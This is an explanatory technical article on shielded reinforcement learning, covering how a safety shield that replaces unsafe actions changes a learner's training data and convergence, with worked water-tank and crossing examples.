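# Training on proposed or executed actions in shielded reinforcement learning

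## What does a shield do to the data a learner trains on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner or agent, finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The learner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which is a problem when they do damage. Shielded reinforcement learning therefore places a module, the shield, between the learner and its environment. The shield checks each action before it takes effect and, if the action is unsafe, executes a safe one instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed the idea for safety rules that can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.

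When a shield replaces the policy's proposed action, it protects the environment but also changes the learner's training data. The record now holds two actions, the one proposed and the one executed, but only one outcome. A training algorithm can credit that outcome to the proposed action, the executed action or both, with or without a penalty for needing correction.

### States, actions and values

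Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives either one action or a probability for each action in every state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the learner looks for a policy that maximizes the expected return.

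The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A learner that knew the action values of the best policy would need nothing more, since it could pick the action with the highest Q in every state. (All of this is standard; Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook treatment.)

The learner has to estimate Q from experience. It could wait until an episode ends and add up the rewards, but many methods update after every step. They add the reward just received to the current estimate for the next state, then move the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. This is called bootstrapping, which Kang, in lecture slides on Sutton and Barto's book, describes as learning "a guess from a guess". An error in one estimate spreads backwards to the states that lead there, so a wrongly credited action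 at one override can distort the values of states several steps earlier.

Two classic algorithms differ only in how they estimate the next state:

| Algorithm | Update after one step |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] |
| Sarsa | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ] |

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that one update closes. Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in the next state, whatever the learner does there. This makes it off-policy, because it learns the value of the best policy from data that another policy may have produced. Sarsa is on-policy. It learns the value of the policy that generates the data, since it uses the estimate for the action a′ that the learner takes next, even if that action is a poor one chosen for exploration. A shield makes both formulas ambiguous because a could mean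 either the proposed action or the executed one, and so could a′ in Sarsa.

### One step through a shield

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of shielding methods with hard guarantees, describe the check as a safety function φ(s, a). It equals 1 if the shield has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if some way of staying safe remains open afterwards, so the check looks further ahead than the next state. It also errs on one side. It may reject an action that would have done no harm, but it never passes a dangerous one, provided the model of the environment behind it is right. Write a for the proposed action and ã for the executed one. Then:

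- ã = a, if φ(s, a) = 1;
- ã = a safe substitute, if φ(s, a) = 0.

In replacement, the shield substitutes a safe action chosen at random or by a failsafe controller. In projection, it substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. A shield can also use action masking, which removes unsafe actions from the policy's options before it chooses. In the plain discrete case, masking leaves only one action to record at each step.

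Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve, once switched, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save heating energy, but it isn't told how energy use depends on the water level. Because an open valve can let in 6 litres before it may be closed, the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

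Suppose the level is 95 litres and the valve has been closed for some time (the figures are invented). The policy proposes a = open, but the shield executes ã = closed. A second later, the level is 94.5 litres and the learner receives a reward of −2 for energy use.

That reward and that new level resulted from a closed valve. The learner has not seen what opening it would have done, and never will while the shield works. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, warns that a shield of this kind can break the link between an action and its reward, and recommends tying the reward to the shield's action. The shield also changes the mix of actions in the data. As Krasowski and colleagues point out, projection concentrates executed actions on the boundary of the safe set, whereas random replacement spreads them evenly across it, and neither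 pattern matches what the policy would have produced by itself.

### Four update rules

Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible training data into four kinds of tuple. The table gives the survey's name for each kind and its effect on the tank example under Q-learning. In the calculations, both actions start with an estimated value of −10 at 95 litres, the best estimate at 94.5 litres is −8, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and the penalty p, where there is one, is 5.

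| Rule | Survey's name | Training data after an override | New Q(open) | New Q(closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed-action | naive | (s, a, r, s′) | −9.6 | −10 |
| Penalty | adaption penalty | (s, a, r − p, s′) | −12.1 | −10 |
| Executed-action | safe action | (s, ã, r, s′) | −10 | −9.6 |
| Both-actions | both | (s, ã, r, s′) and (s, a, r − p, s′) | −12.1 | −9.6 |

When the shield does not intervene, ã equals a and the four rules coincide.

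Without a penalty, the update target is −2 + 0.9 × (−8) = −9.2, and the estimate moves halfway there from −10. Under the proposed-action rule, this update applies to opening the valve, which now looks better than keeping it closed, so a learner that follows its estimates will propose opening it again and the shield will override it again. Under the executed-action rule, the update applies to keeping the valve closed. The estimate for opening it stays at its initial value because no tuple ever contains that action in that state. The penalty rule lowers the estimate for the rejected action but doesn't update the estimate for the substitute, while the both-actions rule updates both.

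Of the 17 general-purpose methods in the survey's comparison that replace or project actions, six train with the penalty rule, five with the proposed-action rule and two with the executed-action rule, while four fit none of these categories. Krasowski and colleagues expect the proposed-action tuple to suit on-policy methods better, because the executed-action tuple makes the learner update on an action that its own policy did not choose, which is normal only in off-policy learning.

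Papers use "penalty" for two different operations and do not always distinguish them. One adds a negative amount to the reward received, and the other replaces that reward with a fixed negative one. In the tank example the two give similar results. Adding −5 gives a reward of −7 and lowers the estimate for opening the valve to −12.1, while replacing the reward with −5 lowers it to −11.1. They differ much more if the substitute action earns +20. Adding −5 then leaves a reward of +15, which makes the rejected action look excellent, while replacement still gives −5.

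Even then, if the learner bootstraps in the usual way, the target still includes the value of the next state, which also results from the shield's intervention. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes that value as well. Its learner updates the executed action normally and gives the rejected action a fixed target of zero. The convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so no action can have a value below zero. In the water tank, where every reward is negative, a target of zero would raise the estimate for opening the valve from −10 to −5 and make it the learner's highest-valued action.

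### What Alshiekh and colleagues proposed

The survey's comparison lists Alshiekh and colleagues under the executed-action rule and puts no method under the both-actions rule. But in their own paper, the agent always updates the executed action with the reward received, and they propose two options for the reward the rejected action should get.

The agent can assign the unsafe action it proposed a negative reward r′ in place of r, and so learn that the action is unsafe in that state without ever having violated the safety rule. It can instead assign the action the same reward r that the executed action earned. The learned policy may well then include unsafe actions, which Alshiekh and colleagues consider harmless because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

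They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of just one. The shield executes the first safe action on the list, or one of its own if none is safe, and the agent can update the rejected entries too. If the shield rejects all three actions on a list, the agent can make four updates from one step in the environment.

So the survey's label fits only the part of the method that never varies. Krasowski and colleagues do mention in their text that Alshiekh and colleagues also propose updating on both actions for additional training information. Alshiekh and colleagues also used such updates in the grid-world experiments of the 2017 paper, where the agent updated at least two actions whenever it picked an unsafe one. The survey's "both" does not quite match either of the original options, because it adds a penalty to the received reward, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues replace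 the reward or leave it as it is. None of the survey's four labels covers the option of giving both actions the same reward.

Later authors have overlooked this part of the paper. Alshiekh and colleagues set out the options, though only in terms of the reward and without an update formula. Nine years later, Goodall and Belardinelli write that prior work does not explain how corrected actions enter the value update, which is too broad a claim about the field. Their main comparison is with Recovery RL, which trains a separate backup policy and, by their account, treats the proposed action as the executed one.

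### Which process, and for how long?

Whether the proposed-action tuple is false depends on the process that the designer wants the learner to optimise. The tuple pairs "open" with the results of a closed valve, which can make it look false, as can the name "naive". *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between treating the shield as part of the environment and treating it as part of the policy.

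If the shield is part of the environment, the learner acts in a shielded process with transition probabilities P(s′ | s, ã), where the executed action ã depends on the state s and the proposed action a. Proposing "open" at 95 litres is then an action that leads to 94.5 litres, and (s, a, r, s′) is an accurate sample. In the underlying process, which is the tank without a shield, the same tuple is wrong and the accurate sample is (s, ã, r, s′). Adding a penalty for interventions also changes the goal, because the learner then maximises reward minus penalties.

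According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded process is a Markov decision process only under certain conditions. The shield must choose its substitute actions from a fixed distribution, which may depend on the state and the proposed action but not on training progress. The learner must also observe whatever the shield keeps in memory, unless the state already reveals it. In the tank, that memory includes the time since the valve last switched.

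Much of the conflicting advice in the literature arises because authors assume different processes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates values, learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) treats the shield as external to the update rule, leaves the choice of algorithm open, and aims to maximize the return of the policy, shield and environment running together. These positions are compatible once the process each assumes is stated, but few authors state theirs.

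A designer also has to decide whether the shield stays on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that it does, under both of their options. Even with a punishment, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, and an equal reward gives the learner no reason to avoid them. While the shield is on, a policy that proposes opening the valve at 95 litres performs as well as one that proposes keeping it closed. Without the shield, the first policy opens the valve, and the tank can overflow within three seconds.

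## Does it matter whether the shield acts before or after the policy chooses?

When the water tank holds 95 litres, a shield that masks actions only lets the learner choose to keep the valve closed. A shield that corrects actions afterwards lets the learner choose to open the valve or keep it closed, but the valve stays closed either way. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first preemptive shielding and the second post-posed shielding.

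A preemptive shield turns the underlying process into a new Markov decision process with the unsafe actions removed. The remaining actions keep their old transition probabilities and rewards. Under a post-posed shield the unsafe actions stay available but have the effects of safe ones. If κ(ã | s, a) is the probability that the shield executes ã when the policy proposes a, the new transition probabilities are

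P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã κ(ã | s, a) P(s′ | s, ã).

For a safe action, κ puts all its weight on the action itself and nothing changes.

While the shield is on, the best achievable return is the same whether it acts before or after the policy chooses. The value of proposing an unsafe action is the average value of its possible substitutes, which can't exceed the value of the best safe action. The shield's position does affect how much there is to learn, since a post-posed shield leaves redundant actions in the table, and it affects what the training record contains.

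### Where the choice of action returns under a mask

For a discrete set of actions, Krasowski and colleagues define a masked policy that sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first action is unsafe, the masked policy gives them 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This rescaling also enters the gradient of a policy trained this way. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the shield once, before training, then gives the learner a yes-or-no entry for each action at every step.

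Since a and ã coincide under such a mask, the proposed-action and executed-action rules record the same tuple. But Q-learning also uses actions that nobody took. Its update looks up the highest estimate in the next state, and that search has to respect the mask too:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ restricted to the safe actions in s′.

Suppose a learner in the water tank starts with all estimates at zero. Experience then lowers the estimate for keeping the valve closed at 94.5 litres to −8. The estimate for opening it there stays at zero because the mask always blocks that action. From 95 litres, with a reward of −2 and γ = 0.9, the restricted target is −2 + 0.9 × (−8) = −9.2. An unrestricted maximum uses the zero instead and gives −2. Later experience can't correct this error, since the learner never opens the valve at 94.5 litres, and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states.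 If all rewards were positive, the zero would do no harm, because some safe action would soon have a higher estimate. With a neural network, the effect is harder to predict, because the estimate for a masked action depends on how the network generalises from the other actions.

Applying the mask only when the learner picks its action will therefore still produce wrong values. The target must use the next state's mask, so a learner that trains on stored transitions must also store that mask or recompute it. Sarsa avoids the problem because its next action has already passed the mask.

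The same precaution applies to a post-posed shield under the executed-action rule, because rejected actions also keep their initial estimates there. Under the proposed-action rule, the maximum can include all actions, because every action the policy can propose has an outcome in the shielded process.

Continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, bring back the difference between a and ã. A mask can't delete entries from a list that has no entries. The method that Krasowski and colleagues propose instead shrinks the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range:

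ã = (a − min A) × (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A) + min A_φ.

Here A is the full action range and A_φ is the safe range. Suppose a torque can range from −1 to 1, but only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe in the current state. A proposed 0.8 becomes 0.4, and a proposed 0.4 becomes 0.2, even though 0.4 was already safe. When the policy proposes 0.8, the executed-action rule credits the outcome to 0.4. If that outcome was good, the policy learns to propose 0.4, and the environment receives 0.2. Krasowski and colleagues call such tuples inconsistent. The mismatch goes away only if the learner applies the same rescaling to every action before looking up its value. The proposed-action rule avoids this mismatch because the rescaling is fixed for each state and can count as part of the environment.

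This mask also requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, which may exclude many safe actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) presents three methods that extend continuous masking to convex sets. On four benchmarks, the generator mask and the ray mask did best, while the distributional mask performed worse and took longer to compute.

### Why learning still converges behind a fixed shield

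Alshiekh and colleagues argue in four steps that a learner behind a shield faces a Markov decision process, even though nobody designed the environment as one. They conclude that standard convergence proofs apply.

1. Treat the shield as a machine with a finite number of memory states q. Its next memory state depends only on the current one, the state of the environment and the executed action.
2. Combine environment and shield into one process with states (s, q).
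3. Give this product process the actions that the learner can choose. Under a preemptive shield these are the safe actions. Under a post-posed shield they are all the actions, and an unsafe one has the effects of its substitutes, weighted by κ.
4. The next state (s′, q′) and the reward now depend only on (s, q) and the chosen action. This makes the product a Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes converges here.

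The algorithm's own requirements still apply. Q-learning, for instance, has to keep trying every available action in every state.

The argument also holds only if the learner observes q. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the policy proposes opening the valve. Under the three-second rule, the shield keeps the valve closed if it closed one second ago, but lets it open if it closed five seconds ago. A learner that observes only the water level therefore gets two different outcomes for the same observed state and action, in proportions that depend on its own earlier behaviour.

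Showing the learner the shield's memory can add many states to the learning problem. Even for the small water tank, the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve to compute the shield has 602 states. They show that the learner can do without this memory when the safety rule concerns single moments, as "the tank must not overflow" does, and the latest observation determines the state of the shield's simplified model of the environment, because the shield then needs no memory of its own.

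The convergence argument is harder to apply to rules about the past. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a shield to stop a robot from returning to a region that it visited within a set number of steps. If the robot proposes the same move from the same place twice, the shield may allow it once and correct it the other time. The policy receives the robot's observations but not the shield's history. The robot stays just as safe, but the convergence argument would not cover a learner trained behind this shield unless the observations happened to reveal the history.

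The other condition is that κ stay constant over time. Drawing a safe action at random satisfies it, as does using a fixed backup controller. Substituting the safe action the learner currently rates highest does not, because the ratings change during training. That arrangement is better described as masking, where the learner makes the choice and the process stays fixed.

### Several proposals at once

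Alshiekh and colleagues allow the learner to give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This method falls between the two kinds of shield. If the list ranks every action by estimated value, the shield executes the safe action with the highest estimate, which is also what a masked learner would pick when it isn't exploring. If the list has only one entry, the method is ordinary post-posed shielding.

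One list can yield several updates, but these are not independent observations, because the learner has sampled the environment only once. The extra updates add information about which actions the shield rejected.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield's choice depend on the whole list, which makes the list the action in the product process. The convergence argument therefore applies if the learner keeps a table of values for lists. A robot that ranks three of its four moves has 24 possible lists, so a table of values for single moves is smaller, but it fits the argument less neatly. The result of ranking an unsafe move first then depends on which move comes second, and that changes as the learner revises its ranking, so the unsafe move's value keeps changing too. This need not hurt in practice. In one of their grid worlds, only a learner with lists of three and no penalty found the best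 path.

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) object on more practical grounds that the designer has to fix the length of the list in advance.

### Shields that change during training

Computing a shield before training requires a model of the environment, and many tasks lack a good one. Several recent methods therefore improve the shield as data come in, which breaks the condition that its restrictions stay fixed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that condition and, in the next list item, recommends shields that tighten or relax their risk threshold according to the agent's performance, without mentioning that these conflict with the condition.

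In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained Q-learning agents in five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. Their shield starts with the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which it estimates from the learner's experience. By default, the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

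Updates to the shield temporarily lowered the reward in three of the five environments. The first update had the largest effect. Before it, the shield had no data and nearly every action looked unsafe, so it allowed only actions that were close to the safest available. Afterwards it allowed a very different set, and the agent, as Brorholt and colleagues put it, "effectively experiences a different environment", while its estimates still described the old one. The reward recovered as the agent adapted to the new shield.

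Q-learning can still converge if the updates stop at some point, because it can start from any initial estimates. The convergence argument then applies from the last change onwards, as long as the learning rate hasn't already become too small.

A cautious shield can also cut off the data it needs to improve. Suppose the designer tolerates a 20 per cent risk and the data so far put the risk of an action somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. A shield that uses the upper estimate blocks the action. The learner then never takes it, so the estimate never gets more precise, and the action stays blocked however long training continues, even if its true risk is 10 per cent.

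Brorholt and colleagues respond by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which it does in 5 per cent of steps. In two environments, the agent found better routes that one confined to permitted actions missed. In some of the others, ignoring the shield made no significant difference to the reward. But this means the shield no longer covers every action during training, which was its purpose.

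No tested update interval worked best in every environment. In one where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, recomputing the shield every 250 episodes gave a final reward of −2.32 and no unsafe episodes, while recomputing it every 2,000 gave a reward of 12.92 and an 8.2 per cent chance of an unsafe episode. In another, with scattered sinkholes, the reward was 84.78 with an interval of 500 episodes and 57.05 with an interval of 1,000.

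Another option is to treat what the shield has learned as part of its memory. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses bounds on the environment's unknown parameters. These bounds start very loose, which makes the shield very conservative at first. If the rule for revising the bounds never changes and the learner can see their current values, the product process in a fixed environment is again a Markov decision process, with a larger state. But convergence also requires the learner to return to the same states many times, and bounds that only tighten never return to earlier values. Resetting the bounds each episode would allow those returns, but it would also make the shield very conservative at the start of every episode.

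*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a method that relies less on the shield during learning. A safety term in the training objective encourages the policy to cause few violations, and an adaptive shield filters the policy's actions at execution time. The method needs a dataset collected beforehand and has so far been evaluated only in simulation.

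### What each kind of shield needs

A preemptive shield needs the whole safe set, or at least a large part of it, in every state. For discrete actions, Krasowski and colleagues say the computation needed to find this set is proportional to the number of actions. If the shield can verify only one or two actions quickly enough, the learner has too few to compare and can't find the best. A post-posed shield needs to check the proposed action and have one safe substitute ready. The computation this takes does not grow with the number of actions if a backup controller supplies the substitute, but it does if the shield draws the substitute from the full safe set.

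However, every state must have at least one safe action, and Kim and colleagues point out that most shielding techniques do not ensure this. They check before deployment that their shield can always return a safe action. In continuous spaces, it returns the safe action closest to the proposed one.

The learning algorithm also affects which shield is easier to add. Common algorithms such as deep Q-learning have masked versions, which make it easy to add a preemptive shield. For an algorithm without a masked version, a post-posed shield is easier because it only overwrites the policy's output. For the same reason, it can protect a policy that has finished training, even one that outputs a single action without scoring the others.

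A policy that is shielded only after training will be safe but may perform badly, because it learned in an environment without the shield. According to Jin and colleagues, it can oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck before reaching its goal. They have the agent relearn in simulation when it foresees trouble. The agent copies its value estimates for the states within reach, updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield on, and acts on the updated copy.

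Their algorithm records both the proposed and the executed action and uses them for different purposes. It stores real outcomes in the environment model under the executed action, because the model has to describe what the environment does. It credits simulated value updates to the proposed action, because those values have to reflect what happens when the agent proposes an action and the shield responds.

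## What does Q-learning converge to when trained on proposed or executed actions?

Tabular Q-learning keeps one value estimate for each pair of state and action. According to *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024), these estimates converge to the action values of the best policy if the learner visits every pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. For each pair, the rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move away from any starting value, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random noise dies out. A rate of 1/n at the n-th visit meets both requirements. The usual way to keep visiting every pair, according to *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action with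 the highest estimate otherwise.

A permanent shield doesn't change the learning rates, but it does change which state-action pairs the learner can visit. An action is blocked in a state if the shield rejects it every time the policy proposes it there. The policy can still propose a blocked action any number of times, so the proposed-action rule learns a value for it from data. Under the executed-action rule, the action keeps its initial value because it is never executed in that state.

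### A blocked crossing

This invented example has two states and a discount factor of 0.9. In state 1, the learner can choose Stop, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, or Continue, which gives no reward and leads to state 2. In state 2, it can choose Wait, which gives a reward of 1, or Cross, which gives a reward of 10, and both end the episode. Crossing is dangerous, but the reward doesn't reflect this. The shield always replaces Cross with Wait.

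Without the shield, the most rewarding plan is to continue and then cross, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from state 1. With the shield on, continuing can earn only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the learner should stop and take 3. The table compares the true values without the shield to the values Q-learning reaches with it on. The last column gives the return from state 1 when a learner follows those values with the shield on.

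| Values | Cross | Wait | Continue | Stop | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values without a shield | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Proposed-action rule | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Executed-action rule, starting from 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Executed-action rule, starting from 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Executed-action rule, starting from 5, with only safe actions in the target | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

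### A blocked action takes the value of its replacement

Under the proposed-action rule, the learner records a reward of 1 for Cross whenever it proposes crossing. Cross and Wait therefore both end up at 1, Continue ends up at 0.9, and the learner stops.

In general, the rule solves the shielded process. If κ(ã | s, a) is again the probability that the shield executes ã when the policy proposes a, the values settle where

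Q(s, a) = Σ_ã κ(ã | s, a) [ R(s, ã) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, ã) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ],

with R(s, ã) as the expected reward for the executed action. The shield executes only safe actions, and it leaves a safe proposal unchanged, so the expression in square brackets is simply the value of proposing ã. For a blocked action, the equation shortens to

Q(s, a) = Σ_ã κ(ã | s, a) Q(s, ã).

This average equals the value of the best safe action only if the shield always picks a best safe action. In state 2, Wait is the only safe action, so proposing Wait and proposing Cross have the same value. This tie matters only if someone removes the shield.

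ε-greedy exploration is enough here, since proposing an action counts as visiting it. Krasowski and colleagues report the same conclusion from work by Gros and colleagues (2020) on projection: Q-learning needs no modification if it trains on the proposed action.

All this assumes a fixed shield. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) also considers supervisors who inspect the whole policy, including what it would do in other states. Such a supervisor may allow an action in one state and later block it there because the policy has changed in another state. Fixed transition probabilities cannot describe this behavior.

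Q-learning converges to the same limit if it updates both actions with the same reward, which is one of the two options that Alshiekh and colleagues proposed. Both tuples are correct because proposing Cross had this result and proposing Wait would have had it too. The learner may learn faster because it gets two updates from one step, but it ends up just as indifferent between Cross and Wait.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested convergence in a simulated version of their water tank where energy use depended only on the state and had several local minima. Q-learning and Sarsa both reached an optimal policy with and without the shield, and both did so much faster with the shield. This supports the claim that Q-learning can still find a good policy under a fixed shield. The test doesn't separate the effect of the training rule from that of the shield, since shielded and unshielded learners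 also learned from different data.

### A blocked action keeps its starting value

When Q-learning trains on executed actions, its update equation contains no term for the shield. Each tuple records what the environment does after the executed action, and the target uses the highest action-value estimate in the next state, even if the shield would block that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that this rule converges to the optimal action values of the underlying process, whatever modifies the actions, if every action is executed infinitely often in every state. They warn that ε-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee this condition when something can modify the learner's choices.

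A permanent shield makes the condition fail for every blocked action. Suppose all estimates in the example start at 5 and the learning rate is 1/n, so the first visit to a pair replaces its starting value. Training then goes as follows.

1. The learner tries Stop, receives 3, and lowers its estimate for Stop from 5 to 3.
2. In another episode it tries Continue. The highest estimate in state 2 is 5, so the estimate for Continue becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.
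3. In state 2, whether it proposes Wait or Cross, the shield makes sure that it waits. It receives 1 and lowers its estimate for Wait to 1.
4. From then on, Continue looks better than Stop and Cross looks better than Wait. The learner continues, proposes Cross, receives 1 for waiting, and updates Wait again.

The learner receives the disappointing reward in every such episode but always records it under Wait, which already has the right value, so more training won't help. Random exploration will sometimes choose Stop, but that only confirms that Stop is worth 3.

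High starting values normally encourage exploration, because the learner tries actions it overestimates and then lowers their estimates. The learner also proposes a blocked action if it overestimates it, but that estimate never falls because the action is never executed.

The values still converge, though not to those of the underlying process. Write Q₀ for the starting value of a blocked action. The value of each safe action a settles where

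Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max { best safe Q(s′, ·), best blocked Q₀(s′, ·) }.

This equation describes a fictitious process in which taking a blocked action gives a reward of Q₀ and ends the episode. The usual convergence proof applies to that process, provided the learner keeps executing every safe action. The designer's choice of initial Q-values therefore in effect sets the reward for each blocked action.

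In the example, the result depends on where Cross starts:

- Below 1, the learner stops in state 1 and would propose Wait in state 2.
- Between 1 and about 3.33, it still stops in state 1 but would propose Cross in state 2.
- Above 3.33, Continue is worth more than 3, and the learner gives up the 3 it could have had.

The damage can also start several steps before the blocked action. Discounting shrinks a starting value of 5 by a tenth at each step back, so if the crossing were four steps from the choice between Stop and Continue, it would still add 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.28 to the value of continuing. The learner would prefer to stop only if the crossing were at least five steps away.

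Missing data is only part of the problem. If Cross started at 10, its correct value in the underlying process, the learner would have correct values for all four actions, as in the first row of the table, but would still earn only 0.9 behind the shield. If the shield let Cross through once in a hundred times, Q-learning would eventually learn the correct value of 10 for Cross, and a learner following its estimates would earn 0.9 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) ≈ 0.98 on average instead of 3. The theorem's condition would hold, and the result would suit a designer who plans to switch the shield off, as with occasional interruptions in training, but not one who plans to keep it on.

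### Repairing the executed-action rule

If the shield stays on, the maximum in the target should be taken over only the safe actions, as it is under a mask. Continue then gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the learner stops. Cross keeps its value of 5, so the learner may still propose it if exploration takes it to state 2, but the 5 no longer affects any other estimate. If the learner also picks its own actions from the safe set, it becomes an ordinary masked learner. This fix requires a post-posed shield to check every action in the next state, as a preemptive shield does, which may take too much computation.

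A simpler fix is to start every estimate at or below the lowest return that any policy could receive. If rewards can't fall below −2 and the discount factor is 0.9, that return is −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20. A blocked action then can't raise the maximum, because every safe action's estimate will eventually be at least as high. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which actions the shield will block. However, this weakens exploration, since untried actions look bad and the learner depends on random choices to try them. The method also works reliably only with a table, not with a neural network.

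Low starting values can lead the learner to propose an allowed action without help from the shield. In the table's third row, Cross has no data and stays at its starting value of 0, while Wait rises to 1, so the learner proposes Wait. It has learned nothing about crossing, and with a starting value of 2 it would have preferred Cross.

### Random and expert substitutes

The shield's choice of substitute decides how much a learner loses by leaving decisions to it. Suppose state 2 also offers Detour, a safe action that pays 4 and ends the episode. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the learner should continue and take the detour. Under the proposed-action rule, the value of Cross depends on what the shield puts in its place:

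| Substitute for Cross | Value of Cross | Value of Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Always Wait | 1 | 4 |
| Wait or Detour at random | 2.5 | 4 |
| Always Detour, chosen by an expert | 4 | 4 |

If the shield replaces Cross with a random action, the learner has a reason to find Detour and propose it, because proposing Cross loses 1.5 on average. That reason disappears when an expert picks the substitute, because proposing Cross then lets the expert choose, and the expert chooses as well as the learner ever could.

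Early in training, the expert can even make the blocked action look strictly better. If all estimates start at zero and the learner happens to propose Cross first, it receives 4 and raises its estimate for Cross, while the estimate for Detour stays at zero. The learner then keeps proposing Cross and collects the best available reward without learning which action produced it. Exploration eventually raises the estimate for Detour to 4 as well, but this only makes the two actions tie.

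Under the executed-action rule, the same override serves as a demonstration. The learner credits the 4 to Detour and leaves Cross at zero, so it proposes Detour the next time it follows its estimates. An expert's overrides concentrate the data on the action whose value the learner most needs to estimate, whereas random substitutes spread the data over all the safe actions, including poor ones.

Real backup controllers often keep the system safe but do little to complete the task. A controller that brakes whenever a car gets too close to an obstacle is reliable, but the car may never arrive if it keeps braking. Such a controller resembles the shield that always substitutes Wait, and a learner trained on proposed actions does have an incentive to avoid triggering it. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues construct substitutes an arbitrary but fixed safe action, so how much an override lowers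 the return depends on which action the construction picks.

Experiments give only indirect evidence on these incentives. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) compared random and failsafe substitutes in a power system. Learners with either kind initially performed better than an unshielded learner, and failsafe substitutes led to better results than random ones. The comparison measured performance with the shield in place, so a learner that relied on a good failsafe controller throughout would also score well.

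In their simulated quadrotor task, Krasowski and colleagues found that learners trained on proposed actions triggered the shield much less often when it substituted random safe actions than when it used projection. This would be expected from the values above, since a projected action is close to the proposed one, while a random substitute may be far from it. But the result is an average over five algorithms, only one of which is a version of Q-learning, and the two kinds of shield also produce different training data.

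### When is the result the best safe policy?

In the original example, without the detour, the proposed-action rule finds the best return that any safe policy can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds much more widely, including for continuous states and actions. The paper calls the shield a safety filter and requires it to rule out failure with certainty, not just with high probability.

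Their proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can stay for ever without failing. An action is safe if every state it might lead to lies in this set. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged, so it never intervenes without need. The theorem has three parts:

1. Whatever the policy proposes during training, the system never leaves the safe set.
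2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within some margin of the best return in the filtered process, the same policy run through the same filter comes within that margin of the best safe policy in the original process.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also assumes some technical conditions on continuous spaces. Convergence also requires the algorithm's own conditions to hold, such as suitable learning rates and enough exploration.

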